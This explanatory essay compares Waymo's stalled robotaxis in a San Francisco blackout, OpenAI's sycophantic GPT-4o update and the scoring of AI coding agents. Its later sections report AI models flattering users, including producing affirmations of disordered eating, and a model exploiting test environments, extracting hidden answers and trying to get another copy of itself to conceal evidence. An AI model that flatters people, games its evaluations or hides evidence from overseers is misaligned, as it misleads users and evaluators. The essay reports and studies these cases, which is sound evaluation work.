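Waymo cars hampered three emergency responses. Firefighters who went to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown. An ambulance encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

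### Other people's accounts

Waymo described the event as a rare test that its cars had mostly passed. It told the Commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's new rules to address. At a city hearing in March 2026, however, its representatives apologized for the disruption and took full responsibility for "communication gaps".

Mayor Daniel Lurie spent part of the evening texting the locations of stalled cars to one of Waymo's chief executives. According to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), he later said of the company that they "need to do better" and should have been more proactive. William Riggs, an engineering professor, defended Waymo in the same article. He thought the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to cross without a human check.

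Passengers' accounts are harder to find. Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride. The Commission asked Waymo whether the stopped cars had passengers and how those passengers got out. Waymo replied with its general instructions, which tell riders to stay seated and belted but let them leave if they choose. It did not say how many people had been inside.

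Other road users posted videos of the blocked streets, and Waymo announced its suspension after many of these had appeared (Mission Local, 2025). Seven of the city's 42 incidents involved public transport vehicles stuck behind Waymo cars, one of them for 41 minutes. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that Joseph Augusto, a rideshare driver, said outside the March hearing that he didn't think robotaxis were safe. He competes with them for passengers, but he could still be right.

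Some of the disagreement was over evidence. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo's chief executive told the mayor that the locations he had sent were clear before seven o'clock. City dispatchers kept calling the hotline until about eight, although those calls may have been about other cars. Waymo's detailed records would help settle these questions, but the company had claimed they were confidential.

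However, better records would not settle whether the service failed, because Waymo and the fire department were judging the cars by different criteria. The cars could have handled most dark traffic lights safely, as Waymo said, and still have got in the way of emergency crews, as the fire department said.

### Safety standards for systems that work as intended

ISO 26262, a long-standing international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as a short circuit that makes a car brake on a motorway. It is much less helpful when the electronics work properly but the designers have specified the wrong behaviour.

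ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this second problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It applies to functions that depend on a good understanding of the car's surroundings, from emergency braking to fully automated driving. The hazard must come from a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification is inadequate for some situation or the system doesn't perform well enough, as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian in low sun. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, but not malfunctions or cyberattacks, which have their own standards.

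The waiting cars look mostly like a case of inadequate specification, which the 2004 dependability taxonomy calls a specification fault. Waiting for a remote assistant's answer is sensible if answers come in seconds, but it becomes hazardous if hundreds of cars do it at once and answers take minutes. The assistants are people, not part of the car's electronics, but the designers intended the car to wait for them.

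Engineers who use ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They try to make the known hazardous scenarios safer and to find the unknown ones through analysis and testing. San Francisco argued that this scenario was foreseeable, because everyone knows that big power cuts and earthquakes will happen. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

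In July 2026 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. In a letter to developers, NHTSA called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term ISO 21448 uses, and rejected the idea that such scenes were rare "edge cases". NHTSA was writing about emergency scenes in general, not judging the December power cut, but it clearly thought a car could be unsafe without a broken part.

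### Who decides that a risk is unreasonable?

Both standards aim for the absence of "unreasonable risk", since no car can be free of all risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The judgement is made by society's standards, so it doesn't depend on whether a particular manufacturer accepts the risk or a particular passenger worries about it.

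The definition doesn't specify how engineers should find out what society's moral concepts are, or what to do when people disagree. Riggs and the fire department would probably give different answers about how long a car should wait at a dark junction. In practice, ISO 26262 gives engineers the more manageable task of rating each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. The combined rating determines how strict the safety requirements must be. Two engineers can at least compare their ratings and see where they differ, although some of the moral judgement is already built into the rating scheme.

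The word "risk" also narrows the question, because both standards treat harm as injury or damage to people's health. They don't cover a traffic jam that only makes people late, but they may cover one that delays an ambulance if the patient gets worse.

### STPA for a stalled car

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, allows a broader list of harms. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method because accidents can happen even when every component works, if the components interact badly. In their 2018 handbook, she and John Thomas tell analysts to begin by asking stakeholders which losses they find unacceptable. These may include deaths, injuries, property damage, a failed mission or a ruined reputation.

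The analyst then works backwards from losses to hazards and system constraints. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For example, a car standing across a junction is a hazard even if the street is empty, because at another time an ambulance might need to get through. A system constraint is a condition that the system must meet to prevent a hazard.

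Suppose the analyst of a robotaxi service at first consults only the company and its passengers, and then also the fire service. The time limits here are invented:

| Stakeholder | Loss | Hazard | System constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and passengers | Someone in or near the car is injured | The car enters a junction in the path of other traffic | The car must not enter until its path is clear |
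| Company and passengers | A passenger doesn't complete the trip | The car stays in a traffic lane when it could safely move | The car must drive on or pull over within five minutes |
| Fire service | Someone dies because a crew arrives late | The car occupies a route that an emergency vehicle needs | The car must clear the route within 30 seconds of the vehicle's approach |

A car that waits for four minutes at a dark junction meets the passengers' constraints, as long as it crosses safely afterwards. If an ambulance is stuck behind it for most of that time, the car breaks the fire service's constraint. The car behaves the same way in both cases, but including the fire service's loss in the analysis adds a requirement that the first analysis lacked.

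Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and looks for unsafe control actions. These are commands that lead to a hazard because someone gives them at the wrong time, fails to give them, or lets them continue for too long or stop too soon. One unsafe control action for the robotaxi would be:

*The remote assistant confirms too late that the car may cross, while the car is blocking an ambulance at a dark junction.*

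The analyst then asks how this could happen. Perhaps the assistant doesn't know about the ambulance, or the requests are in a queue that isn't ordered by urgency. In the earlier queue example, a car that asks for help after ten minutes has 40 requests ahead of it and waits two minutes. That is within the passengers' five-minute limit but far over the fire service's 30-second limit. The designers could meet both limits by moving requests from cars that are blocking emergency vehicles to the front of the queue. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the March hearing it had created a kind of triage for operational problems.

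Hiring more assistants could also help. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser quoted in Cyprus Mail, thinks the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But an assistant who deals with one car at a time may not be able to clear a street. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. An analyst who draws the diagram for a single car could easily miss this.

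The constraints can conflict. Letting cars cross without permission, as Riggs suggested, would clear the road sooner for an ambulance but might cause more collisions. Pulling over before the junction would avoid both problems if there were room at the kerb. STPA reveals the conflict, but people still have to decide how much extra collision risk to accept for a faster ambulance.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

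Courts face similar questions after someone has been hurt. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive judges a product by the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. It doesn't apply in California, but suppose a similar power cut happens in Munich after the directive takes effect, and a patient suffers lasting injury because a driverless car blocks her ambulance.

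The manufacturer could not defend itself just by showing that the car had waited as designed, because the design itself may be why the car was not safe enough. A court reached that conclusion about the wheelchair that met its 1 GHz specification. It also would not matter whether the patient had assumed that driverless cars never block ambulances, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect.

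The directive lists circumstances for the court to consider, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its effect in combination with other products, and any relevant safety requirements. A court might ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen a large power cut, and what traffic rules require of any vehicle in front of an ambulance. The remote assistance might also matter, because the directive counts a digital service as a component of a product that needs it for one of its functions. It is less clear whether this would cover the human assistants.

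Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power. Under the directive, such an update would not by itself prove that the earlier product was defective. But a company that controls its cars' software after selling them or putting them into service remains responsible for defects that arise while it has that control, even if the cars were safe enough on their first day.

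This test relies on judgement, so two courts could reach different conclusions about the same car, but each would have to base its reasons on more than the maker's document or the patient's disappointment. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The 1985 directive, whose test was also based on the safety a person was entitled to expect, continues to apply to products that reached the market before then.

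### Are the requirements open-ended?

An engineer might object that a method based on stakeholders' losses has no natural end. Bus passengers, shopkeepers with blocked entrances and rideshare drivers who are losing work could all add losses to those of the fire service. If each loss produces requirements, nobody will ever finish designing a safe car.

The objection has some force, because the STPA handbook doesn't specify which stakeholders an analyst must consult. But the method limits how their answers affect the analysis. The analyst has to draw a boundary around the system and include only hazards that its designers or operators can do something about. For Waymo, that includes a car standing in the road but not the fire at the substation. The handbook also recommends using a few broad hazards, ranking losses if necessary, and recording any losses the analysis leaves out. A rideshare driver's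 lost income could be a real loss that Waymo openly excludes from its safety analysis.

Starting from hazards also keeps the list of requirements shorter than starting from causes. During the fireworks on 4 July 2026, robotaxis stalled in crowded streets, and some took three or four hours to remove (CBS News, *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*). In November, several Waymo cars stalled in floodwater (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). A single limit on how long a car may block a lane would have covered both events, which a requirement about dark traffic lights would have missed. A flooded car may need different equipment to meet that limit, though.

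Under ISO 21448, developers set limits before release by choosing acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate of a particular kind of accident, and deciding how much testing would show that the car meets them. The EU directive limits compensation to death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, and excludes purely financial loss. A Munich commuter who missed a day's pay in the traffic jam would have no claim under it, and the injured patient would still have to show that the delay had caused her injury.

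These limits work best when the requirement includes a number. In his letter to the state after the July stalls, Lurie asked for a rule that companies prevent disabled cars from blocking traffic lanes. No company could meet that rule if it were read literally, because any vehicle can break down. By contrast, a California law requires robotaxi companies, from 1 July 2026, to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. KQED reports that a city supervisor compared this with the long wait in December. If the law had been in force, a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would clearly have breached it, regardless of anyone's opinion of the rest of the service.

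Other proposals would put more of the emergency services' needs into law. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) describes a supervisor's plan for fines. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes proposed national standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. Under rules like these, a company could no longer leave the fire service out of its analysis just because firefighters are not its customers.

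## A ChatGPT update that tested well with users and was withdrawn

San Francisco's firefighters could see when a Waymo car was in their way, but a person who gets bad advice in a friendly form may notice nothing wrong and may even rate the advice highly. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the release began.

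The problem was sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users even when this makes a reply less accurate or harms their interests. For example, if a baker shows a chatbot her plan for a second shop and has forgotten to include the rent, a sycophantic reply would praise the plan without mentioning the omission. A better reply could point it out and be just as friendly.

### How the training changed

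OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this focus affected the training.

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a scoring system rates the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

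The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement. Suppose the scoring system gives the baker's two possible replies these invented marks out of ten:

| | Accuracy | User approval | Score if accuracy counts for 80% | Score if each counts for 50% |
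|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the rent | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Praises the plan | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

With the first weighting, training favours the reply that mentions the rent. With the second, it favours the praise, although neither reply has changed.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

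OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The update therefore departed from its specification, whatever users thought of it. The training produced what the reward signals favoured, without a crash or a broken part, but those signals no longer matched the Model Spec well enough.

### Good test results and a vague warning

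Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs "offline" evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users. Experienced staff also talk to the new model. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of users who still have the old one.

The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, and chose to release it.

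The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving acceptably. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the tests and the trial over the experts' impressions, which he calls "vibe checks". That is easier to say in hindsight, because a feeling that something is slightly off is weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time without including a test for it.

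Users who complained in public gave more specific evidence. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which it provided. The user was testing the model, but someone who was ill could have received the same reply.

It isn't clear why the trial looked so much better. OpenAI has not published the number of participants, their ratings or the results of the offline tests. Perhaps most people were mildly pleased and a few were appalled, but the average hid the second group, as a good availability figure can hide ten locked-out users. Or perhaps the flattery was pleasant at first and became irritating or alarming with repetition. OpenAI said in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which supports the second explanation.

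In the cloud cases, user-side measurements revealed problems that the provider's monitoring had missed. Here both looked healthy, and the only warning inside the company came from people who judged the model by something other than its ratings.

### The protests over GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time the company thought the service had improved, but many users thought it had failed. Willison (2025) found in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in an online question session with OpenAI's staff. The version users missed did not include the April update.

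They complained for different reasons. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes people who had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that others had built careful working routines that the change disrupted, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post copied by Willison that the component that chooses a model for each question had also broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

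Engineers could confirm the malfunction and repair it. A disrupted routine is a real loss too, since someone who has spent months learning to get good drafts from one model may get worse ones from its replacement, even if the replacement scores higher on every test. It is harder to find a standard other than user preference for judging whether GPT-5 was too cold.

Altman changed course within a day and said paying subscribers on the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. He admitted in a post that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, though he still thought GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reproduces the post). The model was back by 13 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

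OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If 300 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% of them would be 300,000 people. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counted people on the free service, who weren't covered by Altman's offer. If it did, the share was higher among people who could choose GPT-4o.

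TechRadar reported renewed anger at the decision, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to make their own replacements. OpenAI went ahead anyway. In April it had released an update that its trial users liked, despite guidance against it in its own document, but by February it was willing to overrule a small group of users who were very sure what they wanted.

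### What agreeable answers do to people's judgement

Neither episode shows whether sycophantic answers harm the people who like them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or criticized what they had done.

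On a seven-point scale, participants who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one. They were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

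The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the third experiment, nobody independently judged who had been right, and according to an earlier version of the paper, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The first two experiments are better evidence of distorted judgement because participants' views could at least be compared with an outside verdict.

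In one of those experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A developer may therefore be able to remove the unearned agreement while keeping much of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

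The ordinary model was somewhat sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. They also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Apparently the other 38% included things they had not thought of. With the more sycophantic model, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and choices ended up about as far apart as they were without AI.

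These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared flattery with criticism rather than with having no adviser. A mildly sycophantic assistant could be better than none but worse than a candid one. The studies also cover different topics, and people probably have less pride at stake in a tax calculation than in a quarrel with a friend.

The two studies also differ on what people like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) may help explain the difference. Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic, and assigned about 50 people to each version to discuss public policy. Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written.

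When a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. But people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions above the uninstructed one, although with groups this small, a modest difference could easily go undetected. So users may rate an assistant lower for disagreeing with them without wanting ever more praise. This would fit the April update, which took ChatGPT past a level of agreement that people had been happy with.

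Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails, as graded by another language model. Less sycophantic feedback may therefore not always give better results. The emails were complaints about noisy neighbours and receiving the wrong headphones, which most people can probably write adequately with or without flattery.

### Approval now, approval later and interests

If a system fails only when its user judges that it has, the April update was a success for the contented users in the trial and became a failure for each user who later objected. This definition records opinions accurately, but it gives OpenAI no reason to look for a problem among people who are still pleased. It also shares a weakness with defining dependability as users' trust, because Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic model more.

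A developer could instead ask users for a considered judgement, after they have had time to see how the advice turned out. OpenAI moved in this direction when it said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Suppose 100 people show an assistant their business plans, and 30 of the plans contain a serious mistake. In this invented example, a flattering assistant praises every plan, while a candid one points out the mistakes:

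| | Flattering assistant | Candid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve at once | 90 | 75 |
| Users who approve a year later | 72 | 83 |
| Users whose mistake the assistant left unmentioned | 30 | 0 |

Fewer people approve of the candid assistant than of the flattering one at first, but more do after a year, when some people have discovered their mistakes and others have come to appreciate the warning. But 72 people still approve of the flattering assistant. Most of them had sound plans, and a few have not yet found out what they missed.

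Considered approval therefore works only if people learn the truth, and *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) shows how they can fail to. In this study, novices worked on a machine-learning problem with chatbots of high and low sycophancy. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory that the participant still believed at the end. Another did badly with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own questions, much as a subpostmaster might have blamed himself for a shortfall that Horizon had created.

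Some users do change their minds. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, describes people who lost motivation and doubted their own work once they realized that ChatGPT's praise had been flattery. Others valued the validation as emotional support. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may know that the chatbot's replies are flattering, and it would be odd to insist that it had failed her.

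The third possibility is to measure how the service affects people's interests, whatever they say about it. This is easiest when the task has a correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover the rule behind a set of numbers, which was that the numbers were even. A sycophantic assistant offers examples that fit the user's guess. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up in twos might see 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and never see 6, 40, 2, which would show that the guess was too narrow. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the rate among those who worked with an ordinary GPT model. Working with the GPT model also made people more confident.

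Outside such puzzles, people can disagree about what someone's interests are, as with the cash machine's daily limit. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologize, which is usually good for a friendship but may not be good for someone whose partner bullies her. It is also hard to say what was in the interests of the users who lost GPT-4o. A psychologist might think a lonely man would be better off without an AI companion and still expect him to suffer if it vanished overnight.

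The three criteria suit different parts of the service. Users' preferences almost settle whether the tone is right, and OpenAI had little reason to think that people who liked GPT-4o's style were mistaken. But whether the baker's plan includes the rent doesn't depend on her approval, so her thumbs-up is only weak evidence that it does.

A developer that overrules satisfied users also needs a standard it can state in advance. Otherwise, it could justify any change by claiming to know what is good for them. For sycophancy, that standard was the Model Spec, but OpenAI wrote it and could rewrite it, much as a design team can lower its own goals. OpenAI also earns money when people come back, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a model that agreed with them. Publishing the standard at least lets outsiders check a model against it. After April, OpenAI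 said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour, even when the trial results looked good.

### Would regulators count it as an incident?

Two official definitions do not depend on what users think. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

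The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises on economic policy, defines an "AI incident" in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its list of harms is similar but broader, and harm to health need not be serious. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard".

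Both definitions depend on harm. Neither requires a malfunction, so the April model can count as a failure even though it did what its training had rewarded. The definitions also don't require anyone to have perceived a failure at the time, although in practice somebody has to notice the harm and connect it to the system.

The affirmations about hunger are a clear example of an AI hazard. They would have become an AI incident if a person with an eating disorder had followed them and fallen ill, and a serious incident under the AI Act if the illness had been serious. OpenAI's accounts mention risks to mental health but do not identify anyone the update injured, so this evidence establishes only that the release was a hazard.

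The protests of August 2025 fit these definitions less well. A user whose health suffered because GPT-4o was removed would have been harmed by the absence of an AI system, and it is debatable whether that counts as the system's "development, use or malfunction". Annoyance and cancelled subscriptions don't meet either definition.

OpenAI had no duty under the AI Act to report the April update, because the reporting rules did not yet apply, and the OECD's definition creates no legal duties. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce this a year later. Models on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension would have covered GPT-4o, released in May 2024, but not GPT-5, which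 came out five days after the duty began.

A separate reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

A developer that released a similar update to a newer model today would have to report a suicide or serious illness that it could trace to the model's answers, but probably not that a million people had become slightly more certain they were right in their quarrels. A controlled experiment might detect that effect, but it would be very hard to see in any one person's life, and most of those people would have given the answers a thumbs-up.

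## Scoring the work of AI agents

Code is easier to check than advice because a computer can run it. AI agents (language models working with tools) that write software are usually scored by automated tests rather than user ratings. But the scores still depend on what the tester counts as a failure. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a score of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026).

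### Three scores for one model

These scores are 50% time horizons. To calculate one, METR gives a model a range of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a person. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a horizon of 11 hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person 11 hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon does not measure how long the model itself runs.

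METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

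| How METR treats detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard rule put the model roughly level with an older rival, Claude Opus 4.6, and that counting the cheating as success would have put it far ahead.

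An invented example shows how the estimates can spread so widely. A model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length:

| Task length | Solved fairly | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| 32 hours | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 128 hours | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | No data | 100% |

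The horizon is between 8 and 32 hours if cheating counts as failure, and beyond 128 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves none at 128 hours, so the horizon is probably above 32 hours, but how far above is unknown. METR had the same difficulty because it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that beats the tests may not do the job. But that rule may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks fairly. Discarding the attempts where it cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

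All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported incidents, including the model's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to behave much better, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

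To decide whether the model was dangerous, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, not on the time horizon. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

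An agent can pass the tests without cheating and still write code that is unfit to use. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of coding agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem is a report of a bug or missing feature that someone has since dealt with. The agent gets the report and the old code, and writes a change, called a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem and whether everything else still works. In a real project, a maintainer (a person responsible for the code) decides whether to accept a patch.

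METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards in a small study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including 4 that had passed, and found none ready to use. They estimated that the 4 passing patches would each need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a person took for a whole task. All 4 did not include adequate tests, and 3 had poor documentation. But the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and 4 patches is a very small sample.

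For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and said whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

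METR used that 68% as its baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI patch as a good human one. This is reasonable but hard to verify. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have been stricter than the colleagues who first accepted the code. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

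The maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI patches also varied. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers were judging these by a stricter criterion than the tests, so more evidence about what the code did would not have changed their minds.

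The choice of judge also affects the time horizon. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when scored by the tests and 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon but less sure of the exact figures, because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths.

The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

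### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole benchmark.

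The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that was not in the description. One set of tests came from a patch that fixed three bugs, but the agent's instructions described only one.

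These cases are much like the specification faults in the 2004 taxonomy. The agent fails the tests, but it has not failed under any sensible reading of its task.

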